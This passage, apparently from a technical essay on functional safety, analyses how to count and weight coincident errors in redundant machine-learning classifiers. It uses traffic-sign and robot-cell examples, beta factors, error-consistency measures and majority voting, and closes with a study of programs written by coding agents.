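The safety model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies the same thing. It lets a following car assume that the car ahead won't brake harder than a set limit, and it requires every car to keep within that limit. A ghost that makes a car brake harder than that breaks the assumption the driver behind relies on. The hazard therefore depends partly on how the planner responds to a ghost. Limiting braking force could make some hazardous ghosts benign, but it would also lengthen the stopping distance for real obstacles.

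Ghost detections can reduce safety even if they never cause a collision. If a robot cell stops ten times an hour when nobody is there, its operators have an incentive to switch off the classifier, which then can't detect people who do enter.

### Where published definitions draw the line

Weast asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object correctly in 59 frames out of 60, or does not see something a mile away. He says a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. He counts a failure if Mobileye's model would have required the car to act differently had the sensor been correct. Failing to see an object 50 metres off the side of the road does not count, because the car would have acted the same if it had seen it.

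In their search for Openpilot crashes, Zhong and colleagues counted only collisions and left out harmless faults. They included only collisions in the car's own lane because Openpilot combined its sensors only to control speed. The search also favoured scenes in which the car closed in on the vehicle ahead, so it was well suited to finding missed detections and poorly suited to finding false detections that get the car hit from behind.

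Counting errors that could lead to an incident can give a much larger total than counting only those that did lead to a crash. Suppose a camera misses 1,000 objects during a test. For 50 of them the car should have braked, and in 3 of those cases it would have crashed, because in the other 47 the pedestrian or the other driver got out of the way. Weast's rule gives 50 failures and a crash rule gives 3, although the other 47 are also dangerous failures in the sense of IEC 61508. A crash rule is easier to apply, but its count depends on how well other people happened to react.

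Even the point at which harm begins is open to dispute. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, describes an Airbus A340 that overran the runway at Quito in 2007 and had to be scrapped. This was an accident under United States rules but not a hazardous event under IEC 61508, because it hurt nobody. Ladkin also complains that the standard gives no guidance on how close to the harm a hazardous event must be in the chain of causes. A wrong label is usually several steps away from any injury, so an analyst has to decide where the chain starts.

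### Weighting errors by their consequences

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) states, "We cannot simply count classification errors." It argues for weighting them by importance but acknowledges that this may be difficult. An analyst could start with the acceptance criterion in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, which requires the system to detect each pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of N images, often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. The following example applies this criterion with invented numbers.

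1. *Set the critical range.* A car travels at 50 km/h, starts braking 0.3 seconds after a detection and slows at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 18 metres to stop. If N is 10 images, at ten images a second, it covers another 14 metres while collecting them. The critical range is 32 metres.
2. *Set the detection rule.* The classifier must find the pedestrian in at least 8 of any 10 consecutive images, with a position error below half a metre.
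3. *Score each pedestrian.* A pedestrian 60 metres away does not count, even if the classifier misses her in every image. Nor does one missed image out of 10 at close range. Three missed images out of 10 at close range are a failure.
4. *Weight each failure.* One simple weight is the share of the car's kinetic energy that remains at impact, (v² − 2ad)/v², where v is the speed, a the deceleration and d the distance left for braking.

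In the 60 km/h example with the 30 camera frames, the last step gives different weights to three failures that a plain count would treat as equal. With a required run of 5 frames, channel A reacted too late and the car hit the obstacle at 24 km/h, which gives a weight of 0.16. With a run of 10, the impact speeds were 46 km/h for A and 60 km/h for B, with weights of 0.58 and 1. If the car brakes as soon as either channel detects the obstacle, the joint failure with a run of 10 has the smaller weight, 0.58.

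The result depends on the choice of weight. Kinetic energy is the same whether the car hits a pedestrian or a plastic barrier, and a threshold for serious injury would rank the same impacts differently. A hundred slow impacts may also add up to the same weighted total as a few fatal ones, so it is safer to publish the number of hazardous errors alongside the total.

### Two channels wrong in opposite directions

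Two channels can both be wrong on the same demand while only one makes a hazardous error. If one classifier reads a 60 sign as 80 and the other reads it as 50, the first error would make the car go too fast and the second too slow. Similarly, if the distance estimates for a person at 3.00 metres are 3.30 and 2.70 metres, the larger could keep the robot running too long and the smaller could stop it too early.

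Two classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question about the same demand cannot make opposite errors. If a person is in the robot cell, the only possible error is a miss, and if the cell is empty, the only possible error is a false detection. But in a camera frame that contains several people, one channel may miss a child on the left while the other reports a nonexistent person on the right. The miss is hazardous, and the false detection may be benign. They count as a simultaneous error if the demand is the whole frame, but as two separate errors if the demand is the individual object.

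The photographs of traffic signs do not show the traffic, so an analyst has to judge each mistake from the labels alone. Suppose an error counts as hazardous if a car that obeyed the wrong label would go faster than the true sign allows, or would fail to stop or give way. All the other mistakes in the data set would make the car slow down or stop unnecessarily, and the analyst treats them as benign. By this rule, each classifier makes 40 hazardous errors and 160 benign ones. The 40 simultaneous errors split as follows.

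| | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hazardous | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Both benign | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| One hazardous, one benign | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The figure has to be zero because two classifiers that give the same wrong label to the same sign would make the car do the same thing, so their errors must be either both hazardous or both benign. A comparison of labels cannot detect any of the 24 identical wrong outputs, but only 8 of them would put the car in danger.

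A car that always obeyed the more cautious of the two labels would be safe in all 6 mixed cases, but only because one classifier happened to err toward caution. If developers retrained that classifier to be less cautious, it might read the 60 sign as 80 too. Some of the 6 cases could then become joint hazardous errors, even if the classifier made fewer mistakes overall.

Benign errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. IEC 61508 uses a *safe failure fraction*, which Schneider Electric describes as the rate of safe failures divided by the rate of all failures. Analog Devices also includes dangerous failures detected by diagnostics in the numerator. Without such diagnostics, either traffic-sign classifier would have a fraction of 160/200, or 80%. Another 160 over-cautious errors would raise the fraction to 89% without making the classifier any less dangerous. IEC introduced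 the "no effect" category to stop designers from similarly raising the fraction by including circuits irrelevant to the safety function. For classifiers, it is better to report the rate of hazardous errors per demand than their share of all errors.

### Objections to counting only hazardous errors

A supplier may not know which errors are hazardous, because that depends on the whole vehicle or plant. Analog Devices makes this point about chips, whose makers have to assume a use before they can classify a failure. The IADC Lexicon entry *Dangerous Failure*, which reproduces an ISO definition, goes further and calls the concept irrelevant for an individual item on the shelf. A supplier that sells the same classifier to a carmaker and to a company that maps road signs has this problem too. Reading a 60 sign as 80 may be more dangerous than the reverse for the carmaker, but not for the mapping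 company.

The supplier can leave the buyer to decide which errors are hazardous by publishing the true label and both outputs for every photograph that at least one classifier got wrong. For the traffic signs, that list has only 360 rows. The buyer then needs a table of which mistakes are hazardous in its own vehicle. With 43 classes there are 1,806 possible mistakes, but a few rules, such as "any higher speed limit is hazardous", classify most of them. Labels alone don't describe the situation, so the supplier should also include the images and, where it has them, the speed and the traffic.

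Counting only hazardous errors also leaves less data. The traffic signs yield 40 simultaneous errors, but only 12 are hazardous for both classifiers. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, 40 errors are compatible with a true average of about 29 to 54, and 12 with an average of about 6 to 21. Collecting 40 joint hazardous errors would take about 33,000 photographs instead of 10,000.

The larger count is more precise, but it would be a good substitute only if hazardous errors coincided as often as benign ones. In this example, hazardous errors coincide more often. A better remedy is to collect extra photographs of the signs on which hazardous errors are possible, such as stop signs and low speed limits, and then correct for how often each sign appears on the road. The larger count is still useful as an early warning that two channels share a weakness.

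At very low failure rates, neither count may be enough. Weast proposes that a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem could each have one safety-relevant failure in 10,000 hours, a rate he thinks a fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate in a few months. He calculates that if the two fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million hours. He calls even 10 million hours of test driving infeasible, so no feasible test could check the joint figure. Butler and Finelli found the same problem for software.

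The objection that worries me most is that someone can choose the hazard labels after seeing the results. An engineer who looks at the 12 joint hazardous errors and decides that 4 of them "wouldn't really have mattered" cuts the joint hazardous error rate by a third without changing either classifier, and each of the 4 decisions may sound reasonable.

The order of work in IEC 61508 offers some protection because a team that follows it can write its hazard table before it has any test results. Ladkin explains that engineers work out how a system can fail dangerously in stage 3 of the life cycle, before they design the safety-related parts in stages 9 and 10. In his example of a car, a wheel falling off at speed is a dangerous failure, but an engine cutting out on starting is not. Lundteigen (2026) also treats hazard and risk analysis as a key input to the design in *Functional Safety*, a set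 of university course notes.

Ladkin also says that in practice engineers revisit the requirements many times, so a team will sometimes have a good reason to change the table. In the braking example, a team might discover only during road tests that other drivers follow more closely than it had assumed. When the table changes, the team should rescore all the old results and publish both counts. People who haven't seen the classifiers' outputs should decide the doubtful cases, and any mistake that the table does not cover should count as hazardous until they have classified it. Analog Devices warns that always taking the least favourable reading could make safety unaffordable. That is a serious concern for a whole plant, but in a table of sign mistakes it only keeps a few errors in the hazardous column until someone has looked at them.

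## How the definition changes the dependence figure

The two traffic-sign classifiers make 40 simultaneous errors. Of these, 24 are identical wrong outputs and 12 are hazardous for both classifiers. The measured dependence between the classifiers varies with which of these counts is used and with the formula applied to it.

### Three measures and what they divide by

Let p_A and p_B be the rates at which the two classifiers make a given kind of error, and p_AB the rate at which both make it on the same demand.

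common-cause share = p_AB / p_A

independence ratio = p_AB / (p_A × p_B)

phi = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

The share is coincident errors divided by one channel's errors, so two channels with different error rates have two shares. The ratio is coincident errors divided by the number expected by chance. Phi is the correlation coefficient between two columns of ones and zeros, where a one marks an error. When the two channels have the same error rate, phi equals the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess.

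Measures of dependence differ widely for programs 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment. All of one program's failures coincided with failures of the other, but only 35% of the other's failures were shared. The two failed together about 1,070 times as often as independence would predict, and their phi coefficient is 0.59. Phi can't reach 1 here because the programs have different failure rates. When failures are rare, phi is close to the geometric mean of the two shares, here 100% and 35%.

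For the 10,000 traffic signs, the figures are as follows.

| | Any error | Identical wrong label | Hazardous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per classifier | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Joint errors observed | 40 | 24 | 12 |
| Joint errors expected if independent | 4 | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| Independence ratio | 10 | 252 | 75 |
| Common-cause share | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| Phi | 0.18 | none | 0.30 |

The 4 is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02, and the 0.16 is 10,000 × 0.004 × 0.004. The 0.095 is 4 divided by 42, assuming a wrong classifier is equally likely to output any of the 42 wrong labels. Phi has no value in the middle column because one classifier alone cannot produce an identical wrong label, so there are no separate failure records for the two classifiers to correlate.

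The share in the table is slightly higher than the β in the beta formula because it includes joint errors that happen by chance, which the formula adds separately. If an engineer enters β = 0.2 and p = 0.02, the formula predicts 42.6 joint errors instead of 40. A β of about 18.7% reproduces the 40. For hazardous errors the difference is negligible (29.8% instead of 30%) because very few joint errors happen by chance.

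### Shares and ratios in opposite directions

Counting only identical wrong labels instead of any joint error lowered the share from 20% to 12% and raised the ratio from 10 to 252. The ratio rose because the joint count fell by 40% while the count expected by chance fell by a factor of 42. The share doesn't use the chance count, so it fell by the same 40% as the joint count. For the correlated normal errors, the share also fell and the ratio also rose as the tolerance grew.

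Each ratio has a different maximum. If every error by one classifier were also an error by the other, the ratio would be 1/0.02 = 50 for any error and 1/0.004 = 250 for hazardous errors. If the labels also always matched, it would be 2,100 for identical wrong labels. The observed ratios of 10, 75 and 252 are 20%, 30% and 12% of these maximums, which are the shares again. Most of the difference between the ratios therefore comes from how rare the events are, and a ratio of 252 does not mean "25 times more dependent" than a ratio of 10.

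Using the same 24 photographs, a supplier could quote the 12% to make its pair of classifiers look independent, and a competitor could quote the 252 to make them look dependent.

### Carrying a figure from one event to another

Joint hazardous errors are scarce, so an engineer may measure dependence on all errors and apply it to the hazardous ones. Here, that underestimates the number of joint hazardous errors, which was 12. Each classifier made 40 hazardous errors, so the any-error share of 20% predicts 8 joint ones. Phi predicts about 7.5, and the ratio predicts only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, less than a seventh of the actual number.

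The broad definition is cautious for the joint rate, since the 40 simultaneous errors include all the joint hazardous ones, but not for the share of errors that coincide, because it also adds errors to the denominator. Here it adds 160 benign errors per classifier, of which only 22 (14%) coincide with a benign error by the other, so the share falls below the 30% for hazardous errors alone.

In a real test of this size, the 30% would be uncertain. If each of the 40 hazardous errors is a separate trial, the 95% interval for 12 out of 40 runs from about 17% to 47%. This includes the 20%, so an engineer with only these data couldn't be sure that hazardous errors coincide more often than others, but that uncertainty doesn't justify using the 20%. For a cautious figure, an engineer can use the upper end of the interval, which gives 19 joint hazardous errors.

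### A fairer baseline for identical errors

The figure of 252 is the product of two factors. The classifiers are both wrong 10 times as often as chance predicts. When both are wrong, their labels match in 60% of cases instead of one in 42, which is 25.2 times as often. The one in 42 applies only if all wrong labels are equally likely, which is rarely true.

Leung built it into maximum likelihood voting, a method that uses each program's past reliability to choose the output most likely to be right. When Kim and colleagues implemented the method for avionics programs, they found the number of possible outputs hard to use. The programs returned floating-point numbers, so there were extremely many possible outputs, yet the voter usually received far fewer distinct answers than there were programs. They instead used either the answers the voter received or a fixed number of 20, and noticed no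 significant difference in performance between the two. Kim and colleagues' study of leaderboard answers showed that language models also favour some wrong answers over others.

Suppose that every sign has one look-alike, the same for both classifiers, and that a fraction c of each classifier's errors goes to it. The other errors spread evenly over the remaining 41 wrong labels. Two independent wrong labels then match with probability

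c² + (1 − c)² / 41

and the expected number of identical wrong labels is 4 times that.

| Errors that go to the look-alike | Chance that two wrong labels match | Identical wrong labels expected | Independence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 42 | 2.4% | 0.095 | 252 |
| 25% | 7.6% | 0.30 | 79 |
| 50% | 26% | 1.02 | 23 |
| 77% | 59% | 2.4 | 10 |

A c of 77% fully accounts for the matching, and the ratio returns to 10, the same as for any error. Every row uses the same classifiers, photographs and 24 identical errors.

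Measuring the confusions is better than assuming them, but 200 errors per classifier are too few to estimate the rates of 1,806 possible mistakes. A larger set of ordinary test photographs would be enough, because estimating how one classifier confuses signs does not require joint errors. Similar signs, such as the speed limits, could also share an estimate.

The designer of a comparator still needs the rate of 24 identical errors in 10,000 photographs, which no choice of baseline changes.

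### Why independently developed channels fail together

Before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, the NASA-affiliated statisticians Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. They considered the population of programmers who could write a program to the same specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on input x. For trained models, the population is every model that a training procedure might produce, for example from different random starting weights.

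The derivation has three steps.

1. Pick one input x. Two channels drawn independently from the population each fail on it with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Average over the inputs that the system meets in use. A single channel fails with probability p = E[θ], where E is the average over inputs, and both fail with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − p². Rearranging gives

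P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance can't be negative, so on average two such channels fail together at least as often as independent ones. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for every input, apart from inputs that never occur in use. Even if a project manager keeps the channels as separate as possible, with different teams and no shared code, their failures will still coincide because some inputs are harder than others.

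All three measures can be calculated from p and Var(θ). For an average pair, the independence ratio is 1 + Var(θ)/p², the share is p + Var(θ)/p, and phi is Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)).

For the traffic signs, p = 0.02 and the joint rate is 0.004, so Var(θ) would be 0.0036 if this pair were typical. One pattern that fits is 1,000 hard photographs, on which each classifier errs independently 20% of the time, and 9,000 easy ones, on which neither errs. Each classifier then makes 200 errors, 40 of which they share. The same pattern fits the hazardous errors with about 133 hard photographs and an error rate of 30%. In a population with only these two levels of difficulty, the common-cause share equals the error rate on the hard inputs.

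The pattern also shows what happens when someone changes the mix of photographs.

| Test set | Errors per classifier | Joint errors | Expected if independent | Ratio | Share | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 hard photographs | 200 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 20% | 0.18 |
| All 10,000 and 10,000 more easy ones | 200 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 20% | 0.19 |

On the hard photographs alone, the classifiers appear perfectly independent. Adding easy photographs, on which the classifiers make no errors, doubles the ratio but leaves the share at 20%. If each classifier also made a few scattered errors on them, the share would fall as more easy photographs were added.

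Eckhardt and Lee used the term "coincident errors" for all simultaneous failures, whether or not the wrong outputs matched. They accepted that a detected failure may be less serious, but conservatively assumed that a critical system would have no safe state to fall back on. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem, because the chance of identical wrong outputs is likely to vary from input to input.

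Their argument extends easily to identical errors. Let θ_w(x) be the chance that a randomly developed channel outputs the wrong label w on input x. Two channels both output w on x with probability θ_w(x)², and they can match on any wrong label, so

P(identical wrong output) = sum over wrong labels w of E[θ_w²]

If a wrong channel is equally likely to give each of r − 1 wrong labels, the sum is E[θ²]/(r − 1). If every wrong channel gives the same label on a given input, the sum is E[θ²]. The look-alike pattern lies between these extremes. With 1,000 hard photographs, a 20% error rate on each and 77% of the errors going to the look-alike, the formula gives 40 simultaneous errors and about 24 identical ones, as observed. In this account, the only link between the two classifiers is that hard signs resemble other signs.

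The result is an average over pairs, so a particular pair may do better or worse. A single pair of classifiers is also too few to determine θ. To estimate it, one can train, for example, 20 networks by the same procedure. If 5 of them misread a photograph, both networks are wrong in 20 of the 380 ordered pairs of different networks, or 5.3%. Averaging this figure over all photographs estimates E[θ²].

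Counting pairs also changes the best-known figure in the field, which comes from the missile-interceptor tests. More than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected under independence. A test on which four programs fail contains six failing pairs, and adding up the pairs over all the tests gives 4,550. The expected number of pairs is still about 126, because three programs would almost never fail together by chance. Averaged over pairs, joint failures were therefore about 36 times as common as expected under independence. A designer choosing two programs needs this pairwise figure, because the tenfold excess describes all 27 programs together.

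### Deliberately different development

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every channel comes from the same population. Bishop credits Littlewood and Miller with extending the theory in 1989 to channels whose developers find different inputs difficult. If one development method has difficulty θ_A(x) and the other θ_B(x), both channels fail on x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

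P(both wrong) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. Joint failures are then rarer than independence predicts.

In the robot cell, suppose an ordinary camera misses 10% of people in bad light and a thermal camera misses 10% of people when the cell is hot. Each condition affects one entry in ten, and neither camera misses anyone otherwise, so each has p = 0.01. If the cell is never both hot and dark, the cameras never miss the same person, so the covariance is −0.0001 and the ratio is 0. If heat and darkness are unrelated, the joint miss rate is 0.0001, the same as for independent channels. If the cell is hot whenever it is dark, because the night shift runs the ovens, the joint miss rate is 0.001 and the ratio is 10.

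The possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. A negative covariance can remove at most the 0.0001 that independence would leave, while a positive one can add up to 0.0099. There is some reassurance in the algebra, though. The product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares, so

E[θ_A × θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2

On average, a pair of channels made by two different methods therefore fails together no more often than the average for the two kinds of same-method pair. But if one method is much worse than the other, the mixed pair may still fail together more often than two channels made by the better method.

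### Errors that the output hides

Dependence can also come from where an analyst observes the errors. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor protection programs that failed together far more often than independent faults would, although they had little in common. Each fault affected one of several conditions feeding an OR, which outputs 1 if any condition is 1. A wrong condition therefore shows at the output only if all the others are 0. Those other conditions depend on the same inputs in both programs, so errors become visible in both at the same moments. If the internal errors are independent, the independence ratio at the output is about 1/P₀, where P₀ is the probability that a fault-free program outputs 0. Bishop adds that the missile-interceptor specification contains many such steps, and that his analysis allows ratios of ten or a hundred there.

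A learned controller can have the same structure. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian, a stopped vehicle or a red light, and its two channels each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently of each other. In 80% of encounters with a pedestrian, the car also has to brake for another reason.

| Event counted | One channel wrong | Both wrong | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 5% | 0.25% | 1 | 5% |
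| Missing brake command | 1% | 0.05% | 5 | 5% |

An analyst who scores the detections finds independent channels, while one who scores the brake commands finds joint failures five times as often as chance would predict. Both are right, and the share of misses that are joint is the same either way, because the extra reasons to brake hide four-fifths of the single misses and of the joint ones.

### Chance-corrected agreement

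Machine-learning researchers mostly compare models by agreement, corrected for the agreement that accurate models would have anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to find out whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two human raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

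κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the fraction of inputs on which both channels are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is that fraction for independent channels with the same accuracies. For the traffic signs, c_obs is (9,640 + 40)/10,000 = 0.968 and c_exp is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so κ is 0.18. In this case κ equals phi because the two classifiers have the same error rate. The two measures differ when the error rates are unequal. For programs 8 and 20, κ is 0.51 and phi is 0.59.

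Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image networks and found them more consistent with one another than people were with other people. The two most consistent networks, at 0.793, came from different model families and had 121 and 18 layers. The researchers took this to suggest that combining such networks may help less than one would like. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, changing the architecture did little to change which pictures were hard.

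Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives. The 16 photographs with different wrong labels count as agreement, just like the 24 with the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It keeps the formula for κ but counts agreement only when the outputs match, and it divides the chance agreement on wrong answers by the number of wrong options. For the traffic signs, using only the label each classifier outputs,

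c_obs = (9,640 + 24) / 10,000 = 0.9664

c_exp = 0.98² + 0.02² / 42 = 0.96041

so CAPA is 0.15. With two classes it reduces to error consistency.

CAPA is the better of the two for comparing models, but it is less useful for designing a voter because it changes little with whether joint errors match. It would have been 0.09 if none of the 40 joint errors had matched and 0.19 if all 40 had. A comparator would detect every joint error in the first case and none in the second, yet CAPA differs by only 0.1, because photographs that one classifier gets right and the other wrong dominate the disagreement. The same insensitivity makes CAPA robust to the baseline. Goel and colleagues suggest replacing the equal-likelihood assumption with measured rates where classes have fixed identities, as traffic signs do. If half of each classifier's errors go to a look-alike, this replacement changes CAPA only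 from 0.151 to 0.149 but lowers the independence ratio from 252 to 23.

CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, where the first option is right only for the first question. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models therefore choose the first option each time, so both get the first question right and the second wrong. Error consistency is 1, but CAPA is 0.21 because the models would often disagree if each drew its answers at random from its probabilities. This is a sensible way to measure how alike two models are, but reading 0.21 as a common-cause share would badly mislead an engineer, because channels that always output their most probable label would make the same error on the second question.

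The chance term can also be calculated in more than one way. Scott's pi, a relative of kappa, uses the pooled accuracy of the two raters, while kappa uses each rater's own. Goel and colleagues prefer the second method, and illustrate the difference with two models that are 20% and 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions and agree on half of them. Two such models can't agree that often, since they can both be right on at most 20% of the questions and both wrong on at most 20%. Their point still holds at the real maximum of 40%, where the pooled method gives −0.20, meaning less agreement than chance, and the separate method gives +0.12, meaning more.

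Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend isn't just an effect of accurate models agreeing on right answers.

### What to state beside any beta

A β, or any other dependence figure, is hard to use unless its author states five things.

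- *The unit.* State whether a demand is a frame, an object, an encounter or a drive, because independent failures can look dependent when counted over a long unit.
- *The failure criterion.* State the label set or tolerance, the rule for calling an error hazardous, and how someone checked the reference outputs. Ten wrong reference labels would be enough to raise the identical-error share from 7% to 12%.
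- *The joint event.* Both wrong, both wrong with the same output, and both hazardously wrong gave shares of 20%, 12% and 30%. With more than two channels, state also whether the figure is for pairs or for the whole group.
- *The denominator.* State whose errors the joint count is divided by, and which of them. The 8 joint errors that are both identical and hazardous are 20% of one classifier's hazardous errors but 4% of all its errors.
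- *The input distribution.* State where the demands came from and how many were difficult, because both the ratio and the joint error rate depend on the mix.

For the traffic signs, a usable statement might read: "On 10,000 photographs, taken in proportion to how often drivers meet each sign, each classifier made 40 hazardous errors under the attached table, and both made such errors on 12 of the photographs. β is 12/40, or 30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 47%." The statement should also give the four counts (both wrong, only A, only B, neither) so that readers can calculate other measures.

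## What majority voting needs to know

The four counts that describe two classifiers are not enough for three, because the third may help outvote an error, repeat it, or give another answer. When three channels vote on a label, a designer should count three bad outcomes separately.

- *A wrong majority.* At least two channels give the same wrong label, and the system uses it without any warning.
- *No majority.* All three labels differ. The voter can tell that something is wrong, but the system needs a fallback.
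- *A hazardous wrong majority.* The wrong label that wins the vote could lead the system into danger.

### Adding a third classifier

Suppose a third classifier, C, labels the same 10,000 photographs of traffic signs. Like A and B, it makes 200 errors, of which 40 are hazardous. Every pair of classifiers has 40 simultaneous errors, including 24 identical wrong outputs, 8 of which are hazardous. All three are wrong on 15 photographs. They give the same wrong label on 10 of those, and that label is hazardous on 4 of the 10.

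Adding the shared errors for the three pairs counts a photograph three times if all three classifiers are wrong on it, so two of those counts have to be subtracted.

at least two wrong = 3 × 40 − 2 × 15 = 90

wrong majority = 3 × 24 − 2 × 10 = 52

no majority = 90 − 52 = 38

hazardous wrong majority = 3 × 8 − 2 × 4 = 16

The third line is a subtraction because all three outputs must differ if at least two classifiers are wrong and no two wrong labels match. The next table splits up all the photographs, assuming that, of the 5 where all three classifiers are wrong but do not all give the same label, two labels match on 3 and none match on 2. Any other split would give the same vote totals.

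| Classifiers wrong | Photographs | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,505 | Right |
| One | 405 | Right |
| Two, same label | 39 | Wrong majority |
| Two, different labels | 36 | No majority |
| Three, all the same label | 10 | Wrong majority |
| Three, two labels the same | 3 | Wrong majority |
| Three, all different labels | 2 | No majority |

If the classifiers were independent, at least two would be wrong on about 12 photographs (3p² − 2p³ with p = 0.02), so the 90 is between seven and eight times the expected number. The vote still reduces wrong labels from a single classifier's 200 to 52, and gives a warning on another 38 photographs. Hazardous errors fall by a smaller proportion, from 40 to 16. They make up 20% of a single classifier's errors but 31% of the wrong majorities, so the errors that remain after the vote are more likely to be hazardous than the ones it removes.

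### What pairwise counts leave open

A designer who has tested the classifiers only in pairs can't calculate the 52 wrong majorities. If no photograph misled all three classifiers in the same way, the 24 identical errors of each pair would fall on different photographs, and there would be 72 wrong majorities. If all three gave the same wrong label whenever two of them did, there would be only 24. With the pairwise counts fixed, more agreement among all three means fewer wrong majorities, because the same shared errors fall on fewer photographs. Without a count for all three, the designer should plan for 72. By the same reasoning, the number of hazardous wrong majorities could be anywhere from 8 to 24.

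The count for all three also helps to predict what more classifiers would achieve. If the errors came from 1,000 hard photographs with a 20% error rate, the pattern that fitted A and B, all three would be wrong on only 8 photographs, and here they are wrong on 15. A better fit is about 284 very hard photographs, on which each classifier is wrong 37.5% of the time, plus some 93 scattered errors per classifier. (284 × 0.375² is about 40, and 284 × 0.375³ is about 15.)

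Testing a pair of classifiers cannot distinguish these two patterns, but they differ in how much a larger vote would help. With 1,000 hard photographs, going from three classifiers to five would reduce the number that most of them get wrong from 104 to 58. With 284 very hard ones, the number would fall only from 90 to 78. Adding voters would make the result worse on any photograph that more than half of all the classifiers a designer could train would misclassify.

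### Majority and plurality

In *plurality voting*, which specialists in fault-tolerant software call consensus voting, the most common output wins even if fewer than half of the channels give it. With three channels, this differs from majority voting only when all three outputs differ, and then the voter has to break a three-way tie.

On 36 of the 38 photographs without a majority, one of the three labels is right. A random choice among the three would therefore be right on about 12 photographs and wrong on about 26.

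| Rule | Right | Wrong | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,910 | 52 | 38 |
| Plurality, ties broken at random | 9,922 | 78 | 0 |

Plurality voting gets 12 more answers right but turns 26 warnings into silent errors. That is a poor trade-off for a car that can slow down and look again, though it may be reasonable for a system that has to act on some label.

The difference between majority and plurality voting grows with the number of channels. Suppose five classifiers read a 60 sign as 60, 60, 80, 50 and "no overtaking". No label has the three votes needed for a majority, but plurality returns 60. If they output 80, 80, 60, 50 and "no overtaking", plurality returns 80. Two matching errors among five channels can therefore produce a wrong plurality result, whereas a wrong majority requires three. To predict how plurality will perform, a designer needs to know how many channels were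 right on each demand and how many gave the most common wrong label. If there are only two possible outputs and an odd number of channels, one output always has a majority, so the two rules give the same result.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile-interceptor experiment that Knight and Leveson ran with students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models, each working inside one of five coding tools, and asked each model for one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. The main test then followed the 1986 method, which used a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values was wrong.

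At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess found in 1986, but it doesn't show that coding agents' programs fail more independently than students' programs. One program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, which inflates the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, only about 30 would be expected. At least 419 of the observed joint failures would remain, because Ron and colleagues found 419 within each of the three languages, and the program is in only one of them. The ratio would then be about fourteen.

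They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failed on an input whenever two of its members failed, whether or not the outputs matched. The mean number of failures was 387.44 for a single program and 130.99 for a group. The same rule would give 90 failed votes for the traffic signs, where only 52 end in a wrong majority.

Nearly all the failures that remained after voting seem to come from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 three-program groups, 5,406 contain at least two of these 18, and 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 is 130.96,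 almost exactly the reported mean. Two wrong true-or-false values always match, so here the broad count is probably close to the number of wrong majorities.

On this reading, voting removed almost all failures except the shared mistake, including nearly all those of the worst program. But the shared mistake, which 37.5% of single programs had, still got through the vote in 31% of the groups. Choosing one good program would have worked at least as well, since 27 of the 48 never failed. None of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool failed. Three of those would have made a group that never failed, although a designer looking for diversity would have avoided taking three from one tool.

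### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

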